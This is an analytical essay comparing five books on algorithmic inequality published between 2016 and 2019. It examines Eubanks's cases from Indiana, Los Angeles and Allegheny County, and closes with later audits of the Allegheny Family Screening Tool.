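# Virginia Eubanks's Automating Inequality and the critical books on algorithms of 2016–2019

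## Four books beside Eubanks's, and the argument all five share

Between 2016 and 2019, five authors in the United States published books for general readers that shared a worry that computer systems which rank, score and sort people deepen inequality while appearing neutral. The first was Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), on scoring systems in schools, courts, lending and hiring. O'Neil is a mathematician who left a university post for a hedge fund, worked there during the 2008 crash and later became a data scientist. Three more books followed in early 2018. Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist at the University at Albany, wrote *Automating Inequality*, on the systems that American public agencies use to decide which poor people get help. Safiya Noble, who teaches information studies at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*, on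 how Google's search results represent Black women and girls. Meredith Broussard, a software developer turned data journalist at New York University, wrote *Artificial Unintelligence*, on the limits of what computers can and should do. In 2019 the Princeton sociologist Ruha Benjamin published *Race After Technology*, on racial hierarchy in technologies from soap dispensers to risk scores.

### Terms the books rely on

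These books use "algorithm" to mean any fixed procedure that turns recorded information into an output such as a ranking, a score or a decision. The word covers rules a clerk could apply by hand, such as rejecting a form that has no signature, as well as machine learning, where a program derives its own rules from many examples. The term is loose enough that a complaint about one kind of algorithm, such as a secret statistical formula, does not automatically apply to another, such as a published rule.

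"Predictive risk model" is a narrower term for a statistical model that learns from past records to score people by their estimated chance of a future event. O'Neil examines one at length, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI–R), a questionnaire for prisoners that dates from 1995. Its questions cover convictions and drugs, as well as family, friends and early contact with the police. Statisticians gave more points to answers that correlated with reoffending among earlier prisoners, and the total places each new prisoner in a low, medium or high risk group. Judges in Idaho and Colorado used the result to guide sentences.

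A proxy is a recorded quantity that stands in for something nobody measured. Car insurers, for example, use credit scores as a proxy for the risk of a claim. Evelyn Lamb, reviewing O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* in *Scientific American*, cites the book's figure for Florida, where adults with clean driving records and poor credit paid on average $1,552 more than otherwise identical drivers with excellent credit and a drunk-driving conviction.

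In a feedback loop, a model's outputs change the data that later seem to confirm it. In *Automated Justice*, Raher (2017) gives the example of crime-mapping software that directs police to poor neighbourhoods. Officers there make more arrests for minor offences, and those arrests go back into the data as grounds for sending more police.

An audit tests a system's results, usually by comparing error rates or outcomes between groups. The journalist Julia Angwin and her colleagues did this for risk scores that courts used on defendants. Noble (2018) summarises their findings in her book's first chapter, *A Society, Searching*: the software predicted future crime badly, which harmed Black defendants, and it too often predicted that white defendants would not reoffend.

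### Scoring teachers

O'Neil calls a model a weapon of math destruction when it is opaque, works at scale and does damage. Her opening case is IMPACT, a system for rating teachers that Michelle Rhee, the chancellor of the Washington, D.C., schools, introduced in 2009. The district fired the lowest-scoring 2 percent after the first year and another 5 percent, 206 people, after the second. One of the 206 was Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher with excellent reviews from her principal and parents.

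Half of Wysocki's rating came from a "value-added" score designed by Mathematica, a consultancy. Broadly, a value-added model uses a pupil's earlier test result, adjusted for background, to estimate what the pupil should score this year. The teacher gets the credit or blame for the average gap between the estimates and the actual results.

O'Neil objects that a class of twenty-five or thirty is far too small to judge a teacher by. If pupils' progress varies for reasons unrelated to the teacher with a standard deviation of, say, 10 points, luck moves the average of 25 pupils by about 10/√25 = 2 points, which may be as large as the difference between an ordinary teacher and a weak one. She also doubts the starting scores. Many of Wysocki's pupils came from an elementary school where 29 percent had tested at an advanced reading level, five times the district average, yet in September many of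 them struggled with simple sentences. Newspapers later found suspicious numbers of erasures on tests from forty-one schools, including that one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child who really reads at 50 arrives with a doctored score of 70 and honestly scores 55 by spring. The comparison shows a loss of 15 points even though the teacher raised the child's reading by 5.

The case meets the test of opacity. Wysocki thought that nobody understood the scores, and a mathematics teacher who pressed an official for the details over several months was told that a technical report was coming. It also meets the test of damage, because teachers lost their jobs and had no real appeal. The same official granted that the erasures were "suggestive" but found the evidence inconclusive and the firing fair. The case fits the test of scale least well, since one city's scheme is not large. O'Neil concedes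 that a couple of the book's examples are not huge yet, but she counts them because they could grow, which makes this test rather hard to fail.

She adds a point about feedback that does not depend on scale. Baseball statisticians, her example of healthy modelling, check their predictions against a dozen or so new games a day and correct them. The district had no such check. It fired the people with low scores, and their absence then looked like proof that the scores had worked.

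A reviewer for the Technology Liberation Front, a policy blog hostile to regulating the internet, accepts that Wysocki may have been a false positive but asks about the bad teachers the old system had kept and whether pupils learned more. The reviewer also supplies the missing political background. The chancellor had negotiated a contract that gave the district more room to fire teachers in exchange for 20 percent raises and bonuses of $20,000 to $30,000 for effective ones, and the head of the teachers' union had argued openly that a 50 percent weight for test results was too much. This account attributes the firings to the district and the contract it had negotiated rather than to the algorithm.

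Research summarised by Stanford University found that teacher turnover under IMPACT improved pupils' performance, and that departures of high-performing teachers generally had small and statistically insignificant effects. The University of Virginia's *Study*, a summary of later papers on the years 2013 to 2017, reports slightly more mixed results. When a highly rated teacher left, pupils' results fell in reading but not in mathematics. Only 10 percent of the highly rated teachers left, though, compared with 55 percent of those the district rated "minimally effective", and the weak teachers who stayed improved.

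On average, the evidence favours the district. O'Neil anticipates this in her first chapter, writing that "the point is not whether some people benefit" and that what counts is how many suffer. A district can raise the average with a rating system and still dismiss a good teacher on doctored numbers without a proper hearing. The studies also concern IMPACT as a whole, and the value-added score was only one part of it. Her complaint about due process therefore stands, but outside researchers did find out whether the system worked, contrary to the suggestion that nobody could.

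A review from Loyola University Chicago, *Weapons of Math Destruction*, objects, on a smaller point, that "weapon" is an odd name because the damage in O'Neil's cases is mostly accidental.

### Ranking web pages

The teachers in Washington knew they were being scored. Noble starts with search engines, whose users mostly don't think of the results as a judgement. In 2011, while looking for things her stepdaughter and some visiting cousins might enjoy, she searched Google for "black girls" and got a page full of pornography, though she had not typed "porn" or "sex". The results page she reproduces in the book is dated 18 September 2011.

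Noble's explanation begins with how Google ranks pages. The founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, modelled the ranking on scholarly citation. Each link to a page counts as a vote for it, and pages with many votes rank higher. Noble thinks the analogy hides important differences. Nobody vets links, whereas scholars who cite a work have usually been through peer review. Links can also change daily, unlike printed citations, and businesses can arrange them to suit themselves. Search engine optimisation firms make a trade of pushing clients' pages onto the first screen. Above all, Google makes its money from advertising. In an appendix to the graduate-school paper that described their engine, Brin and Page themselves expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers".

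So anyone with enough money and skill can capture a search phrase that names a group of children. *Coded prejudice* (Fine 2018), a joint review of Noble and Eubanks, aptly compares this to a supermarket of ideas, where commercial clout puts goods at eye level and shoppers take the placement as a sign of quality. According to Noble, 83 percent of search engine users in 2012 used Google, and most of those surveyed could not tell paid results from unpaid ones.

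Noble's wider term for the pattern is technological redlining. Redlining was the practice of marking Black neighbourhoods on a map and refusing them loans, and she applies the word to discrimination by digital classification. Hicks, a historian of computing, extends the comparison in American Scientist (2018), writing that lines across online space determine who can expect the technology to serve them. The term fits credit and insurance scoring better than Noble's own central case, because a lender who redlines withholds something from a particular family, while a search page that misdescribes a whole group harms its members through what other people come to believe.

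Fine notes that when Noble repeated the search a year later the pornography was no longer prominent, and that Noble expected her chapter to be out of date by the time anyone read it. Noble still speaks of oppression rather than a bug, despite the correction, because such bugs keep appearing and keep affecting the same people. Searches for Latina and Asian girls went on returning pornography after the results for Black girls had improved. The correction also undercuts a defence that Google had used elsewhere. When Jewish groups complained that a search for "Jew" brought up anti-Semitic pages, the company said that a computer had produced the ranking and that it could not remove the pages, although it was already filtering out neo-Nazi pages in Germany and France, where the law required it.

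That is a good answer to the "glitch" defence, but it does not fully establish the cause. Noble says she uses only a handful of illustrative searches, so they cannot show how common such results were. Because Google keeps its ranking code secret, she also cannot separate the influence of advertisers from that of ordinary users' links and clicks. She shows convincingly that Google had a motive to tolerate such results, but it is an inference that this motive produced this particular page.

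### Predicting who survives

Broussard asks an earlier question: why did anyone think a computer was the right tool? She calls the usual reason technochauvinism, the belief that technology is always the solution. Few people would openly admit to that belief. Heath (2021), in *Meredith Broussard, Artificial Unintelligence*, describes it more mildly as an overreliance on technology, which is easier to find.

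Broussard's book includes a small machine-learning exercise using the passenger records of the *Titanic*. The program takes details of each passenger, such as ticket class, sex and age, along with whether that person lived, and looks for the pattern that best separates the survivors from the dead. First-class passengers survived more often, so class is a useful predictor. The problem arises when an insurer uses the model to set prices. First-class passengers look like a better risk, so the insurer charges them less for travel insurance and everyone else more. The World Economic Forum's *How probing the Titanic sinking demonstrates the shortcomings of AI* (2018) quotes Broussard calling this absurd: "we shouldn't penalize people for not being rich enough to travel first class". In a release on Newswise, she argues more generally that pricing algorithms that learn from the world as it is will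 charge women, poor people and minorities more.

Reviewers mostly liked Broussard's book but disliked its tone. Aggarwal (2019), in *Book Review*, finds it moralistic in places and too quick to blame Silicon Valley for broad social ills, citing the claim that the Valley's drug culture fuelled the national opioid crisis. Altschuler (2018), in *Meredith Broussard's 'Artificial Unintelligence'*, is harsher. He writes that Broussard's hostility to automation takes her "over the top" and that she would have persuaded more readers if she had considered some of the benefits of digital technology. He also reports that she insists self-driving cars will never be safe.

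In Broussard's defense, she writes programs for a living and does not want fewer computers everywhere. Aggarwal credits her with asking for systems in which people and machines work together, and for cheaper remedies where they exist, such as textbooks for schools that lack them. Her forecasts have held up less well. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. American Scientist's reviewer took from the book a boundary between the narrow numerical tasks that AI does well and the messier ones where it fails, and that boundary has moved a long way since 2018. The *Titanic* argument still holds, because the price is unfair even though the records are true and the prediction is sound.

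### Racial hierarchy behind a neutral surface

The harm in Broussard's exercise came from ticket class, whereas Benjamin (2019), in *Race After Technology*, focuses on race and takes her examples from products on sale. She recalls a well-known hiring experiment in which applicants with white-sounding first names got 50 percent more callbacks than equally qualified applicants with Black-sounding names, an advantage equal to that of eight more years of experience. She argues that software often entrenches such discrimination, and does so faster and less visibly. She uses the term "the New Jim Code" for technologies that reproduce racial hierarchy while appearing neutral or even benevolent. The name comes from Michelle Alexander's *The New Jim Crow*, a book on mass imprisonment as the successor to segregation.

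Benjamin distinguishes four forms:

- Engineered inequity: the design amplifies a hierarchy, as when a contest ranks faces by a standard of beauty that favours white ones.
- Default discrimination: the designers ignore social divisions and so copy them, as when a risk score learns from the records of police who stopped Black people far more often.
- Coded exposure: the technology makes people of colour too visible or not visible enough. Colour film that manufacturers long balanced for white skin is an old example.
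- Technological benevolence: somebody offers the product as a remedy, and it entrenches the problem. "Hot-spotting" in health care uses geographic data to steer resources to areas with many high-need patients, and in Benjamin's view often follows the logic of racial profiling.

The beauty contest was real, and Stephen Kearse describes it in *The Ghost in the Machine*, in The Nation. In 2016 a company based in Australia and Hong Kong ran Beauty AI, a pageant judged by a machine-learning program. Thousands of people entered, and only six of the winners it picked were not white. The company had trained the program on photographs labeled for traits such as facial symmetry, wrinkles and skin colour, and the program learned somebody's idea of beauty from those labels. The result puzzled its makers, so "engineered" in Benjamin's sense cannot mean "intended", and the line between her first two forms,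 engineered inequity and default discrimination, is blurry. The AAIHS review *Race After Technology*, from a society of historians of Black thought, classes a passport-photo checker as engineered inequity because it rejected an Afro as a dark background and read an Asian man's eyes as closed. Default discrimination seems to describe that at least as well.

Benjamin is at her best with small objects, such as the automatic soap dispensers that do not respond to dark hands. The sensor detects near-infrared light reflected from the hand, and skin with more melanin absorbs more of that light. Benjamin accepts this explanation but says it is not enough. She asks why the maker chose that sensor, whether others worked for more skin tones, and how the fault got through testing. People made each of those decisions, and they did not have to be racist to make them. In a scholarly review, Longworth reads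 the whole book as a criticism of the habit of treating each such incident as a one-off.

The Nation's reviewer admired the book but thought that its heavy use of secondary sources could make it read more like a literature review than a focused thesis. The Carolina Planning Journal's *Race After Technology Book Review* similarly complains that the book mentions several apps and their problems without enough context to follow. Both describe accurately how the book reads. But Benjamin is making a claim about a pattern, which needs many cases from many fields, and no one researcher could investigate them all first-hand. Still, each case is only as good as the report behind it, and a collection of striking incidents doesn't show how often the same products work properly. Direct measurement would help. Huq (2021), in *Apps in Black and White*, an essay on the book in the *European Journal of Sociology*,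 cites a study of that kind, a test for racial bias in an algorithm for managing patients' health that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published in *Science* a few months after the book came out.

### The shared argument

The authors knew of one another. Noble describes sitting beside O'Neil in a working group on artificial intelligence and inequality, quotes her at length, and presents their work as one inquiry that each pursues in her own way. Although their subjects differ, the five books share four claims.

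1. The neutrality is only apparent. Somebody chooses what a system measures and what counts as success; in O'Neil's phrase, "models are opinions embedded in mathematics". Noble supports this best, because people take a search page for a plain mirror of what is out there, and the engine's own founders had put in writing how advertising would bend it. On its own the claim is modest. Every model embodies choices, and many of the choices are harmless.

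2. Past injustice enters through the data. Benjamin has the widest range of cases, but Broussard's *Titanic* exercise is the best support, since the data are accurate, nothing malfunctions and the unfairness comes out anyway. For the size of the problem in real records one has to go to O'Neil. Black and Latino males aged fourteen to twenty-four made up 4.7 percent of New York City's population and 40.6 percent of the people whom police stopped and frisked, and more than nine in ten of those stopped were innocent. A questionnaire that asks prisoners about their first contact with the police picks all of this up without ever mentioning race.

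3. The people affected cannot see how the system reached its result, and cannot contest it. This is O'Neil's claim above all, and the Washington teachers are the best evidence for it in any of the four books beside Eubanks's. Noble's case is only half a fit. Anyone can look at a search page, though nobody outside the company can find out why it looks as it does.

4. The burden falls on the people with least power. O'Neil puts it in a sentence: the privileged are "processed more by people, the masses by machines". But her own leading victim was a professional with a principal to vouch for her, and Wysocki had a new job within days. Eubanks supports the claim far better, with automated welfare decisions in Indiana, a register of homeless people in Los Angeles and child-neglect scores in the Pittsburgh area. The people in those systems had nowhere else to apply.

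## Eubanks's account of automated public services for the poor

Eubanks has worked as a welfare-rights organiser, and hers is the only one of the five books devoted entirely to public services for the poor. In *Automating Inequality*, she grants that everyone now lives with automated decisions but argues that officials aim the most invasive and punitive systems at poor people. Her reason, which Rebecca Tushnet highlights in a review for the law journal Jotwell, is that the poor live in "low rights environments", where hardly anyone expects an agency to explain itself, so agencies can try systems on them first.

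### From the poorhouse to the database

Eubanks explains automated public services through the history of poor relief. Many American counties in the nineteenth century ran poorhouses, and often helped only people who agreed to live in one. Conditions were grim enough to deter anyone with an alternative, so agreeing to enter served as a test of need. Later in the century, a movement that called itself "scientific charity" replaced the poorhouse with investigations by caseworkers, who looked into a family's habits and finances and decided whether it deserved relief. Eubanks treats today's databases, eligibility systems and scores as the latest way of separating the deserving poor from the undeserving, and calls them the digital poorhouse.

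Eubanks expects the digital poorhouse to do more harm than the physical one. Louise Russell-Prywata, reviewing the book for the London School of Economics in 2018, attributes this to its speed, its scale and a complexity that hides what is happening. A database is also harder to organise against than a building, because few of the people recorded in it can see it.

Tushnet repeats the book's figures on Aid to Families with Dependent Children, for decades the main cash benefit for poor families. In 1973 nearly half the people below the poverty line received it. Ten years later, after a computerised Welfare Management System was introduced, the share was 30 percent, and by the time of the book fewer than 10 percent got cash help. The dates fit Eubanks's account, but they don't separate the effect of computers from that of political decisions. In 1996 Congress replaced the benefit with one that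 had time limits and work requirements, a change that didn't require new software.

### Indiana

An Indiana family that needed food stamps or Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, used to deal with one caseworker at a local office, which kept the family's papers. In 2006 the state signed a $1.3 billion contract with IBM and Affiliated Computer Services to replace this arrangement. Families now applied online or by phone and faxed their documents to a central office. Staff there handled each case as a series of separate tasks, and every call reached a different person.

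The computer scientist Ernest Davis describes what happened next in *Automating Inequality* (SIAM News, 2018). The centre lost 283,000 faxed documents, and one missing document was enough for a refusal. People took time off work for scheduled calls that never came, and the centre could refuse them if they could not arrange another. The refusal letter gave only "failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility" as the reason, and applicants sometimes spent weeks finding out that a single signature was missing. According to Tushnet, the system counted every error, including its own, as deliberate.

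Indiana denied more than a million applications in three years. Many of those denials were presumably correct, so the error rates are more informative. Before automation, the error rate for food stamps was 5.9 percent, with wrongful denials at 1.5 percent and wrongful awards at 4.4 percent. By 2008 the combined rate was 19.4 percent. Eubanks puts wrongful denials alone at 12.2 percent, about eight times the old rate.

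One of the people harmed was Sophie Stipes, a six-year-old who relied on Medicaid to stay alive. She received notice by letter that her cover would end in less than a month because she had "failed to cooperate". Her parents had made a small mistake in the paperwork. They got the cover back in time, but her father told Eubanks that he couldn't imagine people with fewer skills managing it. Eubanks also describes a woman who lost her benefits while she was dying.

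Pacific Standard's *How America Uses Digital Tools to Punish Its Poor* compares the system to a ticket dispenser stuffed with slips marked "no", and blames a governor, Mitch Daniels, who wanted fewer people on benefits, rather than the computer. Davis also thinks the failure was almost entirely organisational, since the technology was a web form and an ordinary database. Eubanks's own evidence partly supports them, because the contract measured how fast the call centres answered but not whether decisions were right. But the reorganisation did depend on digital files. Call centre staff can't work from one caseworker's filing cabinet, and once the files were central the state could do without the caseworker who would have noticed the missing signature.

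A public outcry later forced the state to take the work back and restore some human contact. Enrolment was still at a historic low in 2018.

### Los Angeles

The Los Angeles system is harder to condemn. Since 2013 the county has used "coordinated entry" to match homeless people with housing, so anyone who approaches a provider joins a common queue. An outreach worker gives each person a questionnaire, the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool, which includes questions about mental health and trouble with the law. The answers add up to a score from 1 to 17, and the most vulnerable people have priority.

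A high score doesn't guarantee housing. The applicant still has to pass an interview with the housing authority, which may decide that a person with so many problems cannot live alone. Caseworkers therefore advise clients to treat the interview like a court hearing, although the earlier questionnaire rewarded them for describing everything that had gone wrong. Those who pass may get a rent voucher, which expires after six months if no landlord will take it. The score also depends on what people will tell a stranger, and some don't mention traumas that would have raised their scores.

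The main problem is a shortage of housing. Tushnet describes a system with 10 beds for every 100 people in need, and reordering the queue does not add beds. A lawyer for homeless people told Eubanks that homelessness was "a carpentry problem". Eubanks calculates that Skid Row, the district where many of the city's homeless people live, has lost over 13,000 cheap units since 1950, enough to house everyone there.

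The county keeps the answers, which Eubanks says 168 organisations can access, and few safeguards keep the police from seeing them. She considers this dangerous because homeless people can hardly avoid committing offences. Someone who sleeps in a park gets a ticket, can't pay it, and then faces a warrant. Pacific Standard's reviewer objects, fairly, that she gives no example of the police using the data this way, so this harm is still a prediction. But thousands of people already disclose intimate facts, and most get nothing in return. Eubanks also profiles a woman for whom the system was a godsend and concedes that it works better than the chaos it replaced.

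### One call to the hotline in Allegheny County

Of the three systems, only the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) is a predictive risk model. Its developers fitted it to nearly 77,000 referrals (reports of suspected abuse or neglect) from 2010 to 2014. The rules used by Indiana's call centre and the Los Angeles questionnaire were not derived from past cases.

When someone calls the hotline, a call screener records the allegation, checks it with the caller and adds anyone else in the household. State law requires an immediate investigation of the gravest allegations, whatever the score. The county may dismiss the rest, which it calls general protective services referrals. These made up 11,751 of the 15,768 referrals in 2017, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018).

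The screener then looks up the names in the county's Data Warehouse. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) counted more than 640 million records in it, on about a million people, from 29 programme areas including mental health, addiction treatment, jail, public benefits and the larger school districts. One click turns the relevant records into more than a hundred factors for each child. The version of the tool Eubanks studied weighted these factors to estimate the chance that a court would remove the child from home within two years if the county investigated, and the chance of another report within two years if it did not. It converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20.

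The screener sees only the highest score for a call. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two children on one call. The older child scores 12 for removal and 15 for another report, the younger scores 7 and 11, and the screen shows 15. The screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor decides. A removal score above a set threshold marks the call as a "mandatory screen-in", which the supervisor can still override. If an investigation follows, neither the investigator nor the court sees the score.

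Eubanks's main objection is that both estimates are of proxies for harm to a child. Another report about a child records what neighbours and teachers did, and a removal records what the agency and the courts did, so any prejudice in those decisions enters the model as fact. The county answers that a judge orders removals after hearing lawyers for all sides. Hospital records, which the model did not use, are better evidence for the county. The rate of hospital visits for self-inflicted injury was 0.65 percent among children with the highest removal score and 0.03 percent among those with the lowest. The score therefore reflects more than official attention, though this does not show that it treats rich and poor families alike.

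The book seems to misstate the model's accuracy. It estimates 3,600 incorrect predictions in 15,000 reports, or 24 percent, a figure that Tushnet repeats and that was apparently obtained by subtracting a reported accuracy of 76 percent from 100. But the developers' measure, the "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen child whom a court later removed had a higher score than a randomly chosen child who stayed at home. Guessing would achieve 50 percent. Nobody can convert this measure into a number of mistakes without first choosing the score that counts as a "yes". The developers also made a mistake by letting siblings be split between the records used to build the model and those used to test it, which inflated the result. The county later lowered the figure to 70 percent.

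Eubanks also describes a feedback loop. A high score leads to an investigation, and a neighbour who sees the caseworker at the door later rings the hotline. If the mother then loses her children, the prediction looks correct. Keeping the score from investigators and judges weakens this loop, but the visit can still prompt another call.

### Two families with the same troubles

An invented example shows why it matters whose records the county holds. The Adamses and the Bakers each have small children, a mother with depression and a father who drinks. The Adamses use a county-funded clinic for both problems and receive food stamps. The Bakers pay privately for therapy and rehabilitation, and the grandparents help with groceries. Callers report both families on the same day for leaving the children alone one evening.

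Suppose the model starts each family at a 10 percent chance of a removal, or odds of 1 to 9, and multiplies the odds by 1.5 for a record of mental-health treatment, 1.6 for addiction treatment and 1.25 for food stamps. Together these triple the Adamses' odds to 3 to 9, a 25 percent chance. The Bakers stay at 10 percent because the county doesn't receive private therapists' notes. Even if food stamps lowered the odds, with a multiplier of 0.8, the Adamses' chance would still be about 18 percent.

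In practice the Bakers might get no score, since the county runs the tool only when it holds more than demographic facts about someone on the call. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), over the whole life of the tool's first version, supervisors sent 31 percent of low-scoring referrals for investigation and only 23 percent of those without a score. That fits Eubanks's argument, though some families without records will have had fewer troubles.

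Eubanks counted a quarter of the model's variables as direct measures of poverty, such as receipt of food stamps or cash assistance, and another quarter as measures of contact with juvenile probation or the child welfare agency itself. But this count doesn't show whether each variable raises or lowers the model's prediction, or by how much.

### The 2018 exchange with the county

*Wired* published an excerpt from the book on 15 January 2018. The county replied with a statement on 31 January. According to the summary on its older web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county complained of "numerous inaccuracies". Eubanks (2018) answered with an open letter on 16 February.

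The county thought it unfair to describe the tool as targeting poor families. Eubanks quoted Erin Dalton, the head of its data office, as telling her, "We definitely oversample the poor." Dalton also said that all the county's data systems were biased but that the data could still help protect children. The two sides hardly differ on the facts. Eubanks calls the officials well-meaning, and they accept that the tool draws on more data about poor families than about others, so "targeting" describes the tool's effect better than their intention.

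The county had pointed out that receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 percent of families, compared with similar families who didn't receive them. Eubanks inferred that benefits raised the score for the other 55 percent, but some of those scores may not have changed, so 55 percent is the maximum. Still, the county's figure is a weak defence, because a comparison based on benefits has little bearing on the Adamses and the Bakers, who differ mainly in who holds the records of their treatment.

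The 30 percent figure comes from the tool's first year, when supervisors declined to investigate more than 30 percent of the children it had put in the highest risk class. The county took this as proof that people were in charge. Eubanks took it for an error rate, writing that staff had thrown these cases out "as baseless". But the figure measures how often supervisors disagreed with the score, and without an investigation nobody established who was right. The county later explained that many of these children were older, with long histories in the system and allegations that staff did not see as abuse. The developers' tests of the second version on investigated cases give a fairer measure of false alarms. Fewer than half of the referrals it flagged as high-risk led to a removal within two years.

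Eubanks's criticism was stronger on the weights. The county had published the list of variables, but she reports that the county and its contractors refused her request for the weights, so an outsider could not tell whether a given record helped or hurt a family. By April 2019 the developers' report on the second version listed the weights as "available upon request". In its *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020), which concerns a newer model, the county's human services department argues that even experts cannot interpret a list of weights, because a strong predictor may drop out of the model when it overlaps with another. That is a good reason not to read single weights as causes. But a critic with the full set could calculate scores for pairs of families like the two above, which is the test Eubanks's argument needs.

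They also disputed the word "automatically". Eubanks had written that a high enough score automatically triggers an investigation, which the county called false. She replied that a process is automatic if it goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it. The county's older page supports her, since it states that calls with the highest scores "must be investigated". But in practice supervisors sent only 63 percent of "mandatory" referrals for investigation in the first year and 61 percent over the life of the first version, which supports the county. "By default" would have been accurate and would have avoided most of the dispute.

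### How far three cases reach

The reviewers largely admired the reporting but doubted how much it could prove. Pacific Standard's reviewer calls the book tentative and "at times conceptually cloudy", because Eubanks extrapolates a national digital poorhouse from three places and rushes to put technology at the centre of each. The reviewer finds something distinctly modern only in Allegheny County. Davis sees no decisive case that computerisation deprived poor people of services or goods, but he also sees no reason to be confident that its benefits outweigh the losses of privacy and dignity. Russell-Prywata, who was readily persuaded, wonders whether readers with different politics would see only a few tragic cases.

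Critics are right that Eubanks's three chosen cases can't show how often automated welfare systems fail. Only the Indiana case includes error rates from before and after automation. The cases are better evidence that such systems can cause harm under quite different intentions, since Indiana's government wanted to cut the welfare rolls while officials in Los Angeles and Pittsburgh wanted to help. All three systems required more information from poor people than anyone asks of the better-off, and in Indiana and Los Angeles the shortage of help was a political choice that software could not fix. Eubanks's remedies therefore mostly concern money and rights.

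### The AFST since the book

Allegheny County still uses the tool, but replaced the first version with a second at the end of 2018. The new version no longer predicts further reports, which Eubanks had singled out as the most biased measure available. Vaithianathan and colleagues give that as one reason for the change, and add that repeated calls could simply reflect a custody dispute. They also removed records of food stamps and cash benefits because the incoming data no longer matched the data used to build the original model. The model still takes some account of poverty, since its new variables include whether Medicaid paid for the child's birth and the poverty rate of the area.

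The county has also strengthened the defaults. Under the second version, supervisors had to justify in writing any decision to dismiss a high-risk referral, and the lowest-risk referrals defaulted to no investigation. A third version had been in use for some years by April 2024, when the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reviewed research on such models. It showed a high-risk label instead of the number when the score was 18 or more and a child under 16 was in the home. The low-risk default had at first applied only to scores under 11 where every child was at least 12. It now covered scores up to 12 where every child was at least 7. Supervisors could still override both defaults, and regularly did. Los Angeles County and three counties in Colorado were using similar tools.

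Eubanks had also warned of a plan to score every baby born in the county. The plan became Hello Baby, a separate model that the county uses to offer voluntary help to families with newborns. Parents can opt out, and the county promises never to use the score in an investigation. To counter racial bias, the model's designers left out predictors "only observed for a sub-section of the population such as Medicaid-funded services". Eubanks had asked for something similar in the AFST, but its second version kept a variable for Medicaid-funded births.

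The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the AFST score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". The 2024 review describes it more exactly as the estimated chance of a safety problem so serious that a judge orders the child's removal. Eubanks's objection about proxies applies to the county's description as much as it did in 2018.

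## Where the authors part, and what later evidence shows

The five authors disagree about whom ranking and scoring systems harm first, whether the systems can be fixed, and who should be held accountable for them. Researchers have kept studying the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) since Eubanks's book came out, and most of the later evidence on these disagreements comes from child-protection agencies.

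### Class or race

Eubanks starts from poverty and counts poor white families among the people whom the digital poorhouse harms. Noble and Benjamin start from race. O'Neil is closer to Eubanks, since she traces the trouble with predictive policing to the link between poverty and reported crime. The Society Pages quotes her line that "the poor continue to get caught up in these digital dragnets". The starting point matters because it determines which groups an auditor compares. An auditor who compares only Black families with white ones can miss a system that treats all poor families badly.

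The argument for starting from class is that families who don't use public services leave little trace in the county's records. Bruce Noel, who oversees the county's call screeners, accepted this in an Associated Press investigation that the Pulitzer Center published as *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022). He expected the people his office deals with to score higher than "white middle class folks who don't have as much involvement with public systems".

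The county eventually gave the model's weights to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which worked with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a statistics non-profit. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* describes several people whose records differed only in whether the county held any behavioural-health history for the alleged perpetrator. Those with the history scored up to 3 points higher, which can lift a family from 15 to 18, a score the county investigates by default. This is close to direct evidence of the harm Eubanks feared for families like the invented Adamses, who used a county-funded clinic.

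The same audit contains the best argument for starting from race. Among households reported between 2010 and 2014, 97 percent of those with a Black member and 80 percent of the others had some record of eligibility for public benefits. Nearly every household in the data has such a record, so it does little to distinguish one reported family from another. Police and court records distinguish them far more. In 65 percent of the Black households, a member had been in the county jail, against 40 percent of the others, and for juvenile probation the figures were 27 and 9 percent. The model excludes race but uses all of these records. The benefits flag is crude, since it counts anyone who ever enrolled in Medicaid, so the Black households may also have been poorer in ways that it doesn't capture.

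The Associated Press story reported research by a team at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on the tool's first two years. Just before publication, the county told the team it used different data and exclusions in its own analysis, and sent a new file. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the full analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The figures below come from the rerun and cover only referrals the county was free to dismiss.

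| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, all high scores | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, "mandatory" scores only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The comparison that drew attention was between a 17.9-point gap from the tool's scores alone and a 7.1-point gap under staff decisions. It is slightly biased against the tool, because the high scores covered 58 percent of all the children, more than staff investigated. But the gap is still 11.7 points when only the "mandatory" scores count, and those covered about a quarter of the children. Stapleton and colleagues' main conclusion, that staff narrowed the gap the scores would have produced on their own, therefore holds. In their first analysis the tool alone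 was 4.5 points more accurate than staff using it, but in the rerun it was 2 points less accurate, so they withdrew any claim about which was better.

Erin Dalton, by then director of the county's human services department, called the exercise a "hypothetical scenario" because the tool is never the sole basis for a decision. According to the county's older web page, the department published a reply in May 2022 that disputed several points in the article, and the Carnegie Mellon researchers then responded to inaccuracies in its account of their work. Dalton's objection is reasonable, but officials and developers had hoped the tool would reduce bias, and the first two rows of the table show that the gap barely changed. The developers' unpublished analysis, which the county gave to the reporters, found no statistically significant effect on the gap.

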